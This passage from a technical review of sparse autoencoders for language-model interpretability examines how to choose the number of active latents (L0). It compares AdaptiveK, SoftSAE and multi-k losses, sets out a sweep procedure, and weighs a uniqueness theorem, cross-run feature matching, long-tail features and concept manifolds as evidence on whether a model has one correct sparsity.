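Here u rescales the complexity to run from 0 to 1, and s controls how steeply k rises. Yao and colleagues set k_min to 20 and k_max to 320. A text of middling complexity therefore gets k = 170, whatever the value of s. If s were 5, the simplest text would get about 43 latents and the most complex about 297. (They also report a text with 394 active latents, which is impossible with these limits.)

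The average L0 depends on k_min, k_max, s and the mix of texts. Yao and colleagues say that their method avoids extensive tuning, but it doesn't establish that a text of medium complexity has 170 active features rather than 60 or 500. The ratings also apply to whole texts, while L0 is measured for each token, and a token in a difficult article may itself be simple.

The main evidence for AdaptiveK is that it reconstructs activations better than seven other designs at the same average L0. The paper also gives examples of interpretable latents and results from SAEBench, but it includes no test on data with known features. The SAEs were trained on the last tokens of only 250,000 texts, so the comparison might come out differently with the hundreds of millions of tokens that are common elsewhere.

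### Learning k by gradient descent

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, train a small neural network to choose k for each input. It computes

k̂ = σ(MLP(x)) · k_max

where MLP is a network with one hidden layer and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns its output into a number between 0 and 1. An ordinary TopK step gives no gradient for learning k̂, because a latent is either in or out. During most of training, SoftSAE instead gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to k̂. The final stage returns to ordinary TopK, since otherwise the SAE could hide information in latents with tiny weights.

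A larger k̂ nearly always improves reconstruction, so the loss needs a penalty to stop k̂ from rising. Stępień and colleagues penalise the average k̂ when it approaches or exceeds a target k. In their experiments, k_max is twice the target. Gradient descent therefore determines how k̂ varies between inputs, but the user still sets the target for its average.

The table gives results for sparse autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The last four columns show each design's absorption score, where lower is better.

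| Target k | SoftSAE's L0 | SoftSAE | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.0 | 0.299 | 0.255 | 0.317 | 0.105 |
| 40 | 36.7 | 0.226 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.056 |
| 80 | 74.4 | 0.093 | 0.159 | 0.116 | 0.015 |
| 160 | 152.7 | 0.038 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.004 |
| 320 | 302.4 | 0.029 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.110 |

SoftSAE's L0 stays just below the target in every row. It has better absorption scores than TopK and BatchTopK from k = 40 upwards, though Matryoshka scores better still at every k except the highest. Raising k from 20 to 160 changes SoftSAE's score far more than switching between SoftSAE, TopK and BatchTopK does, so the value of k seems to affect absorption more than whether k varies by input.

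The learned k̂ varies sensibly across images, with low values for pictures of a single object on a plain background and high values for cluttered scenes or pictures containing text. Stępień and colleagues measured reconstruction, absorption, feature splitting, and the SCR and TPP scores, which Chanin found to be unreliable. They didn't test the recovery of known features. Doing so on synthetic data would be a natural next experiment, because the number of features active on each input would also be known and could be compared with k̂.

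### Training one SAE at several values of k

If the true L0 is unknown, another option is to train the same SAE with one k that is probably too low and another that is probably too high. An experiment on the 20-feature synthetic model, whose true L0 is about 5, used the loss

L = L₄ + λL₈

where L₄ and L₈ are the reconstruction errors at k = 4 and k = 8. One feature, f0, is active on 35% of inputs, and each of the others is twice as likely to be active when f0 is.

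With λ = 1, the combined loss gave f0 its own latent, but clear hedging remained. With λ = 20, the SAE appeared to recover all the features perfectly.

The higher k discourages hedging because it leaves room for f0's own latent to fire, while the lower k discourages degenerate solutions, which depend on spare activations. A rough calculation suggests why λ has to be large. If a latent tilts towards f0 by a small amount ε, the error at k = 4 falls in proportion to ε. The error at k = 8 rises in proportion to ε², because the latent adds some f0 where f0 is absent and activations can't be negative to remove it. The total change is roughly −pε + λqε² for some positive p and q, so the best tilt is p/(2λq). Raising λ from 1 to 20 would cut the mixing to about a twentieth, which might look like perfect recovery.

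The same reasoning suggests that the method may not work for negatively correlated features. A low k makes the latents for these features include a negative amount of f0. At k = 8, the f0 latent can cancel this by firing a little more, which uses a spare activation but adds no error. The toy model has only positive correlations, so it doesn't test this case.

Gao and colleagues had already trained SAEs at two values of k, but they did so to make the finished SAE also work at other values of k. Their Multi-TopK loss adds one eighth of the error at 4k to the error at k. The toy SAE needed much more weight on the higher k than on the lower one, so Multi-TopK would probably do little to prevent hedging.

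With either loss, users of the finished SAE still have to choose k. But if the directions are right, that choice affects only which latents fire, and they can change it without more training.

### A practical procedure

None of these methods can yet choose L0 for a language model automatically. Sweeping over L0 values and combining several kinds of evidence is slower but more reliable. The following steps are one way to do this for a new SAE.

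1. Fix the layer, width and training text, since the best L0 may depend on all of them. Train SAEs at widely spaced L0 values, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, with two seeds at each. In TopK and BatchTopK runs, start with k above its final value and lower it.
2. Plot c_dec for the live latents against L0, and discard the values below the elbow. If c_dec is still falling at the highest L0, extend the sweep upwards.
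3. Look for signs that L0 is too high, such as many dead latents, latents that fire on a large share of tokens, or a sharp drop in agreement between seeds. Check the training settings before blaming L0, because poor training can cause the same problems.
4. If labelled data are available, run sparse probing on concepts close to the intended use. Ignore differences that are no larger than those between seeds.
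5. Choose from the remaining range according to the purpose. A lower L0 makes sense for reading latents one by one, and a higher one for finding every instance of a concept. If the evidence doesn't settle it, choose the higher value, preferably with JumpReLU, which tolerates a surplus better than BatchTopK.
6. Repeat the main analysis at a second L0 from the same range. If the conclusion changes, report both results.

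The sweep could use shorter training runs than the final SAE's, but c_dec and the number of dead latents may change as training continues. So it would be sensible to check at least one L0 with a full-length run.

People who rely on released SAEs can save compute by downloading all the variants for one layer and width and calculating c_dec, which doesn't require running the language model. If c_dec levels off before the highest available L0, the variants on the flat part are reasonable candidates. If c_dec is still falling at the highest L0, even that L0 may be too low.

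## Whether a model has one correct sparsity

The methods above look for a good L0, but they don't show whether a model has one correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that it does, at least for a given SAE width and training text, and that other values give wrong features. The opposing view is that an SAE is one of many useful ways to divide up activations, so different L0 values can suit different purposes.

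A true L0 exists only if the features active on a token can be counted, which requires a definite list of features that are each either on or off. The synthetic data were built to meet this requirement, since every feature is a fixed direction that is either absent or has a strength near 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't study non-linear features. Saying that a model has one correct L0 also means assuming that the goal is to recover the features it stores in superposition. Another L0 might work better for someone who uses an SAE only to find odd correlations in a dataset.

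### A uniqueness theorem

Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only one efficient dictionary fits a model's activations. Let f(x) be the activation for input x, and suppose that for every input

f(x) = A z(x)

where A has M columns of length 1, one for each feature, and z(x) lists the features' strengths, which are never negative. At most K of the strengths are above zero on any input. The theorem has two further conditions:

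- The directions are well separated. For some γ > 0, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries, so no 2K directions are linearly dependent.
- The combinations are rich. For any K features, the strengths that occur when no other feature is active don't all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

If another well-separated dictionary with m directions also reproduces every activation exactly, using at most k directions at a time, the theorem implies that k ≥ K. If m < M, then k ≥ 2K, so a smaller dictionary must use at least 2K directions on some input. If m = M and k = K, the two dictionaries are the same apart from the order of their directions.

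The bound k ≥ K holds because the activations produced by K features span a K-dimensional space, and richness means that finitely many lower-dimensional spaces can't cover them. The other dictionary has only finitely many sets of k directions, so one of these sets must span the whole K-dimensional space, which takes at least K directions. For the other bound, Peng and colleagues show that if k < 2K, every feature can be paired with a different direction in the other dictionary, so that dictionary must have at least M directions.

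An example from Leask and colleagues helps show what the theorem counts as a feature. In it, a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. Or it could have nine latents, one for each combination, and use just one.

Suppose the colours and shapes are perpendicular directions that always have equal strengths. Both dictionaries are then exact, and under the theorem the correct one has nine latents, so K = 1. The six-latent dictionary is smaller but needs 2K = 2 active latents. If the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, one active latent is no longer enough, and six latents with two active is the natural choice, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case because blue and red never occur together. The correct number therefore depends on how the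 strengths vary, not on whether people think of "blue" and "square" as separate concepts.

### What the theorem does and doesn't establish

If the conditions hold, K is a property of the model and does not depend on how an SAE is trained. It is the smallest number of active entries with which any well-separated dictionary can reproduce all the activations.

K is the maximum number of active features on any input, whereas L0 is the average. But if the decomposition is unique, it fixes the number of active features on each input, and so the average over any collection of text. The true L0 then depends on both the model and the text. The theorem doesn't rule out wrong dictionaries when k is larger than K. In the earlier example with two features and a true L0 of 1, a wrong dictionary gave exact reconstructions at k = 2.

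Peng and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't prove such features exist, and that one could take its strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. There are good reasons to doubt that the conditions hold exactly. A feature such as "dog" never occurs without "pet", which violates richness. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context also has only finitely many possible inputs. Finitely many points always fit on finitely many lines, so richness fails for any K above 1. The condition makes sense only as an idealisation in which inputs vary continuously.

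The requirement of an exact fit is also very demanding. Another theorem in the paper says that for almost every choice of M directions in d dimensions, an exact dictionary with m directions needs

k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M

In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary with 10% fewer directions than the model has features would need at least 232 active entries on some input, even if K were only 10. Real SAEs probably have far fewer latents than the model has features, and they avoid needing so many active entries by accepting some error. Once error is allowed, neither theorem determines which k is right.

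The evidence for a definite list of features is therefore indirect. Besides comparing widths, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64 on five collections of text, some of which had no datasets in common. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in an SAE trained on another collection. Principal components, a standard alternative to SAE directions, matched less often, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%. The largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs also shared about 11,000 latents, roughly 8% of each dictionary, based on activation correlations of at least 0.7.

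These results suggest that many SAE features aren't artefacts of one dataset. They are weaker evidence for a correct L0, because SAEs can learn many of the same features without any SAE having the right number of features active.

### SAE features as a useful decomposition

Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained with different random seeds and concluded that SAE features are a practically useful decomposition rather than a complete list of what the model uses. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of them. Among nine SAEs trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

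Many unmatched latents were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. A latent can therefore be meaningful even if most training runs don't find it. If several dictionaries are equally legitimate at one L0, there seems to be little reason why only one L0 should be legitimate.

Disagreement between runs doesn't show that there is no correct list, because training may fail to find it, as happened to TopK SAEs in the synthetic experiments of Choi, Lim and colleagues. Runs could also agree on the common features and differ on the rare ones, as the recovery principle predicts. Paulo and Belrose found mixed evidence for this. The most frequent latents appeared in all nine SAEs and the least frequent in only one, but overall, better-matched latents tended to fire less often.

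Leask and colleagues test the more precise claim that SAEs find "canonical" units. They define these as unique, complete and atomic (they can't be broken down further).

They tested completeness with stitching, their name for the method described earlier of adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher, so the smaller SAE was missing information and not just representing it more coarsely.

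"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents are atomic, meaning they can't be broken into smaller parts, by training a second SAE (a "meta-SAE") on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to reconstruct each direction. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these shared parts leave out much of what the latents represent.

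Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives canonical units and that users should choose a width to suit their task. Their experiments don't show whether the same is true of L0, because they hardly varied it. All eight GPT-2 SAEs had the same sparsity penalty, and L0 stayed between 35 and 44 across all the widths.

If the correct L0 is much higher, the wide SAEs may have learned combinations such as "Einstein" because they couldn't activate enough separate latents. Peng and colleagues explain correlated latents in other large SAEs this way. This explanation would also fit the finding that the large SAE's latents break down into parts that resemble latents in a much smaller SAE. The meta-SAE result is good evidence that these latents aren't atomic, but atomic features could still exist.

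One could test this by training SAEs with 49,152 latents at different L0s, such as 40, 160 and 640, and training a meta-SAE on each. If latents break down just as easily at every L0, a low L0 isn't the cause. If they become harder to break down as L0 rises and then easier again, the best L0 is probably between those extremes.

### Tokens with few features and tokens with many

Even if a model has a definite list of features, the number active can differ between tokens. Suppose half of all tokens have 20 active features and the other half have 180. The true average L0 is 100, but a TopK SAE with k = 100 activates 80 too many latents on half the tokens and 80 too few on the rest. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and the adaptive designs can activate a different number for each token, though not necessarily the right one.

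The average also depends on the text. If three quarters of the tokens were of the simpler kind, the true L0 would be 60. The idea of a correct L0 still holds, but the correct value varies with the input. A correct average is therefore necessary for a correct SAE, but not sufficient.

### Different thresholds for different latents

L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing rates, so errors in individual latents can cancel out. If two features are each active on 3% of tokens, but the latent for one fires on 5% and the latent for the other on 1%, the two latents' combined contribution to L0 is still correct. When the whole dictionary shares one threshold, there may be no L0 that suits every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is true of their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

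Here a separate threshold for each latent replaces the single L0. The true L0 is still the sum of the features' frequencies, but it is less useful as a target. The best threshold for a latent also depends on whether precision or recall matters more, so at that threshold the latent may fire more or less often than its feature occurs.

### A long tail of rare and weak features

A model may have a huge number of rare features, perhaps with no clear end to the list. The true L0 could still be finite, because only a small number might be active on any one token. That depends on how quickly features become rarer down the list.

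*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* assumes that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α). Suppose that an average of 200 of the 32,768 most common features are active per token, and that no feature's frequency can exceed 1. If α = 0.5, including all the rarer features, even infinitely many, would raise the average only to about 206. If α = 0, so that frequency is inversely proportional to rank, the average would be about 285 for the top million features and 450 for the top billion, and it would keep growing as rarer features were included.

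The paper cites earlier evidence that concept frequencies roughly match the α = 0 case, but says that nobody knows the distribution for a model's features. If the tail falls slowly, the correct L0 depends on the SAE's width, as it did for the narrow SAEs in the synthetic experiments. Each width would still have a best L0, but no finite L0 would be correct for the model as a whole unless its list of features were finite.

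Weak features are a bigger problem, because they blur the distinction between on and off. Suppose a token has 200 features with non-zero strengths, distributed exponentially with an average of 1. Counting only those above a cut-off gives very different answers:

| Cut-off | Features counted as active | Squared strength left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 181 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 121 | 1.4% |
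| 1 | 74 | 8% |

The theorem counts every feature with a strength above zero, which would give 200. But an SAE that used 121 latents would add almost no error, and noise could easily hide the other 79 features. In practice, the count depends on how much error one accepts.

A gap between "absent" and "clearly present" would give a natural cut-off, as in the synthetic data, where L0 stayed close to its true value over a wide range of JumpReLU penalties. Training SAEs on a language model at many closely spaced penalties could show whether L0 levels off there too. If L0 fell smoothly as the penalty rose, there would be no obvious cut-off. Of all the complications, this one is the strongest reason to doubt that there is a single correct L0.

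### Features that form curves or surfaces

Some concepts seem to correspond to curves or surfaces, called manifolds, rather than single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for colours, temperatures, years and days of the week. Moving activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens to the centre of the "Thursday" tokens changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shapes seem to affect its behaviour.

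An SAE can represent a manifold with a small group of latents that together span its space, or with many latents that each cover a small region, and these solutions can differ in how many latents are active. For example, on a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, with evenly spaced latent directions, two active latents can reproduce any point exactly, whether the SAE has 4, 8 or 24 latents for the circle. With one active latent, the average squared error is 0.18 with 4 latents, 0.05 with 8 and 0.006 with 24.

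If the SAE activates a second latent only when this reduces the error by more than 0.1, it uses about 1.6 latents per point when it has 4 in total, about 1.2 when it has 8, and exactly one when it has 24. For features like this, a wider SAE needs a lower L0, whereas a long tail has the opposite effect. The circle also violates a condition of the uniqueness theorem, because covering it takes at least three directions in one plane, and these are always linearly dependent.

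This may matter less if a feature's strength also varies. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, SAEs divided a plain circle into ever smaller pieces as they got wider. When the points of a toy manifold also varied in distance from the origin, the SAEs didn't do this, and extra latents soon stopped helping.

There can still be a best k for data made of manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. They measured how well a few latents could reconstruct each shape, and reconstruction was best near k = 4. At lower k, the SAEs split the shapes across unrelated latents. At higher k, many redundant latents fired at each point.

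The Llama SAEs had L0s of 64, 128 and 256, and on average they needed many more latents to represent a manifold than the manifold had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the final digit, each firing on every tenth year, and others for the decade. Because the main measurement averages over the SAEs, it doesn't show whether one of these L0s was better than the others.

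Peng and colleagues reply that manifolds are compatible with a list of separate features. If the strengths of several features vary together, the activations can trace a curve even when the features' directions are unrelated. The number of active features would still be well defined, and the curve would only be a pattern in how the features occur.

If manifolds are the basic units instead, one can count active manifolds rather than active latents. Fel and colleagues do this by grouping directions into blocks and limiting how many blocks are active, without constraining the activations within a block. On synthetic mixtures of manifolds, single blocks explained 93–97% of the variance in each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for a single latent of a TopK SAE. In an image model, the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. If language models are similar, there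 could be a correct number of active blocks per token, but the corresponding L0 would depend on how many latents an SAE used for each block.
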